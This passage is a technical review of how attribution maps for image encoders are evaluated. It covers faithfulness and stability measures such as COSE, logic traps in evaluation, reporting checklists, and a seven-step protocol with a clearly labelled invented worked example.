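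One of the faithfulness measures did not separate the methods. For each image, it changes 20 random groups of pixels and correlates the groups' attributed importance with the change in the output. The methods' average correlations ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. With 20 groups, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.23 across images, almost exactly the reported spread. The measure might still be useful with more groups.

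The sample may also have been smaller than the reported 1,000 images. For four of the eight models, 43 of the 44 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. With 50 images, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Grad-CAM's failure is still too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences among those models' scores could be.

### COSE and encoders trained without labels

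The only one of these large comparisons to include self-supervised training is by Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*. They measure stability instead of removing pixels. A map should stay the same when a change to the image, such as a flip or a shift in brightness, leaves the predicted class unchanged. They call this consistency. It should change when the predicted class changes, either because the image changed or because the network is at a different stage of training. They call this sensitivity. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

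$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity} \cdot \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}}$$

A map that never changes has a sensitivity of zero, and a map drawn at random each time has a consistency near zero, so both controls get a COSE near zero. This is an advantage over many other measures, which give one of the two a high score. But a program could store one random pattern per class and return the pattern for the predicted class. It would score almost perfectly whenever only the brightness or colour of the image changed, even though its maps would contain no information about which pixels matter.

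Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE overall, at 64.7%, and every method scored higher on transformers than on convolutional networks. But the methods' ranking varied with the dataset. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored higher than Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 (62.3% against 51.2%) but lower on photographs of bird species (44.0% against 60.1%).

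One study trained each of four architectures with and without labels, using DINO, MoCo-v3, iBOT and SparK for the self-supervised versions. However, it fine-tuned all the networks to classify images before making any maps. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, and the maps explain a class score, so the results are weak evidence about maps of a frozen encoder's representation.

| Study | Methods | Models | Self-supervised encoders |
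|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 8 | 6 convolutional classifiers | None |
| Nishankar and colleagues | 13 | 1 convolutional classifier and 7 transformer classifiers | None |
| Daroya and colleagues | 7 | 4 architectures, each trained in two ways | As a starting point, then fine-tuned as classifiers |

The best available evidence for frozen encoders is much smaller. Lin and colleagues' results can be used to rank RELAX, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on SimCLR, SimSiam and the X-ray encoder. Within each test, the order is the same for two of the three encoders, and one neighbouring pair is swapped for the third. The rank correlation between insertion and deletion is 0.5 for SimCLR, −0.5 for SimSiam and −1 for the X-ray encoder. Three methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but here the choice of test affects the ranking more than the choice of encoder does.

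### Logic traps

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three reasoning errors that researchers make when they evaluate explanations. Its experiments use text models, but the arguments also apply to images.

The first mistake is to treat human explanations as the truth about a model. In one experiment, a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a document kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases after the questions were deleted. A faithful map of this model might give the question little weight, although most people would consider it essential.

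The second mistake is to treat one attribution method as the standard for judging another. A test that deletes a word and records the change in the output is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. Ju and colleagues compared it with Marg, which averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE, which scores phrases while replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher scores are better in every row.

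| What the test does | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method outperforms the others on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to rank methods, which seems too strong. A deletion test correctly measures how a model responds when a word is removed. The mistake is to present that response as the word's importance in general. The rankings also partly agree, since HEDGE ranks last whether the test deletes the important words or replaces them. It ranks first only when the test alters the unimportant words, which measures whether the remaining words are sufficient for the prediction.

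The third mistake is to call a method unreliable because its map changes when the input barely does. The model may give the same answer but base it on different parts of the input. Ju and colleagues showed this with a pair of networks trained on film reviews. One selected 20% of the words, and the other classified the review from that selection. They then searched for synonyms that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the answer. After they replaced about 10% of the words, the new selection had no word in common with the old one in 31.8% of the reviews.

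Jethani and colleagues showed that a selector trained jointly with a predictor can encode the answer in its choice of words, so a different selection in this experiment may just encode the same reasons differently. The general warning is still sound, and it applies to COSE, which assumes that an unchanged class means unchanged reasons.

Ju and colleagues offer remedies only for the third trap. They suggest testing on models trained to resist small changes and leaving out predictions with low confidence. With an encoder, an evaluator can set a stricter condition by requiring the whole representation, not just the class, to stay nearly the same. Even this does not guarantee that the encoder still relies on the same parts of the image, because the bird and the leaves might each be enough to produce the same vector.

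### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that many disagreements arise because researchers do not state them. Their checklist has ten items:

1. the model and the number that the map explains
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling of the map
3. the reference input
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters the input
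5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the mathematical properties that the method has and lacks
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error
8. the result of a randomisation check
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failure modes that may apply

They also give a procedure for comparing two maps that differ. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then that they share a reference and treat missing features in the same way. The last check is the size of each method's approximation error. The researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. By this standard, saliency and RELAX do not disagree in Wickstrøm and colleagues' study, because they explain different quantities.

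The checklist makes a study easier to reproduce, but a researcher can follow it and still run a poor test. It requires only one measure of faithfulness, so someone promoting RELAX could report insertion and leave out deletion. Yet Sarpong and Commey recommend several measures, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored highest on one measure often scored lowest on another. Their example report for Integrated Gradients gives an insertion score of 0.74 without a score for random maps, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. They also assume that the model outputs a single number, but with an encoder the researcher has to construct one, which makes the checklist's first item the hardest.

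### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that the field wrongly developed methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study.

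The language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 questions they checked. An error rate of 12% is unlikely to change the finding that most papers propose methods, but it could account for most of an 11% share, so the two smaller figures are much less certain.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. In response to another question, 23.5% said they had either not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. They acknowledge that the group is small and may over-represent people who like these methods.

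Their own checklist has five points: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Where studies with people are too expensive, they suggest automatic scores that researchers have already shown to predict success at the task. Nobody seems to have shown this for scores of maps from self-supervised encoders.

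They discuss the objection that deep learning also advanced through methods first and theory later. They reply that anyone could see deep learning's prediction accuracy improve, while explanation research has no such clear signal of progress. This is a good reply, but it supports better tests more directly than it supports better definitions. Label-free importance, RELAX and COCOA all have exact explanation targets, but researchers lack agreement on which target suits which use and a trusted way to check the maps.

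Studies with people can establish that maps are useful, but they don't replace tests of faithfulness. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) writes that a paper need not meet every point on the list and that his own papers do not always do so. The second point may be an exception, since he thinks authors should consider removing claims that are hard to refute.

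### A protocol in seven steps

No source sets out a complete protocol for self-supervised encoders. The following one combines published proposals with inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

1. State the question and the intended use. "Which parts of this photograph made the search engine return these pictures?" can have a right answer, while "which parts matter?" is too vague to test. This step comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues.

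2. Fix the explanation target and give it to every method. The evaluator should also state which vector the target uses and how it is scaled. The general rule comes from Sarpong and Commey, and its application to representations is an inference.

3. Score the maps with a measure that none of the methods optimised. This is an inference from COCOA's tests and from the second logic trap. It may become harder to follow as new methods target the usual measures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, extends the approach behind NEM-U to produce rankings by optimising insertion and deletion curves.

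4. Use several fills, chosen before seeing any results. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state what replaces missing features. Using more than one fill is an inference from the reversals that Picard and colleagues and Ju and colleagues found.

5. Include a case with a known answer. Sarpong and Commey require a randomisation check and recommend planted word cues for text models. The equivalent for encoders, a planted mark that helps to match two views, is an inference.

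6. Add the comparison methods and controls from the previous section. Several of the controls come from Stassin and colleagues, and the full list is an inference.

7. Report the differences between methods image by image, with their uncertainty, and check whether the ranking holds for other encoders. Sarpong and Commey ask for seeds and error estimates, and Duan and colleagues call for a wider range of models and datasets. The comparison by image is an inference from ordinary statistical practice.

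The last step needs some arithmetic. If $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ are the two methods' scores on image $i$, the evaluator computes

$$d_i = s_i^A - s_i^B, \qquad \text{standard error of the mean difference} = \frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\text{sd}(d)$ is the standard deviation of the differences over the $n$ images. Some photographs are hard for every method, and this comparison removes that shared variation. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 over 1,000 photographs, but the differences have one of only 0.05. The standard error is then 0.0016. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 0.0089, which could hide a real difference of 0.01.

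Testing on more images does not make up for testing too few encoders. With eleven methods and eight models, Nishankar and colleagues could only distinguish methods whose average ranks differed by more than 5.34 places. That threshold shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so detecting a difference of two places would take about 57 models. Most studies will test fewer, but they can still report results for each encoder separately and avoid claims about encoders in general.

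### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an image search engine on a SimCLR encoder and wants to know which parts of a photograph determine the ten pictures the engine returns. Two attribution methods, A and B, explain the photograph's average similarity to those ten pictures minus its average similarity to random pictures from the library.

The evaluators delete and insert pixels in 500 photographs, using three different fills for the missing pixels. At each step they record what share of the original ten pictures the engine still returns. The company cares about this share, and neither method optimised it. The scores in the table are averages over the whole curve. The last column shows the difference between the methods, with a 95% interval. Positive values favour A.

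| Test and fill | A | B | Random scores | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grey | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
| Deletion, blur | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Deletion, noise | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
| Insertion, grey | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) |
| Insertion, blur | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) |
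| Insertion, noise | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

Random maps score the same on deletion and insertion, on average, because a random order stays random when reversed. If the two averages differ noticeably in a study, the evaluators should check their code for errors or use more random maps.

Method A wins four of the six comparisons, but that count means little. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, A would win at least four 34% of the time. The comparisons also share the same photographs, maps and encoder, so they are not independent. Two of A's wins have intervals that include zero, which leaves each method with two clear wins. All four remain clear after a standard correction for six comparisons, which widens each interval from ±0.02 to about ±0.027.

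The random scores further weaken the case for A. With blur as the fill, both methods score within 0.02 of random on deletion, and B does no better than random on insertion. The blurred copy probably leaves enough colour and layout for the engine to find the same pictures. A's win on insertion with blur therefore comes from a test that hardly distinguishes good maps from bad ones.

The evaluators can conclude that, for this encoder, A is better at finding regions that preserve the search results on a grey background, and B is better at finding regions whose removal changes the results, with either grey or noise as the fill. They cannot conclude that A is more faithful. An average over all six rows would favour A by less than 0.01 and hide the difference that matters to the company. The company should choose A if it wants to show users a small crop that explains the results, and B if it wants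 to advise them which part to cover to get different results.

Both choices are provisional until the methods pass a test with a planted mark. If the company replaces SimCLR with DINO, it should run the comparison again.
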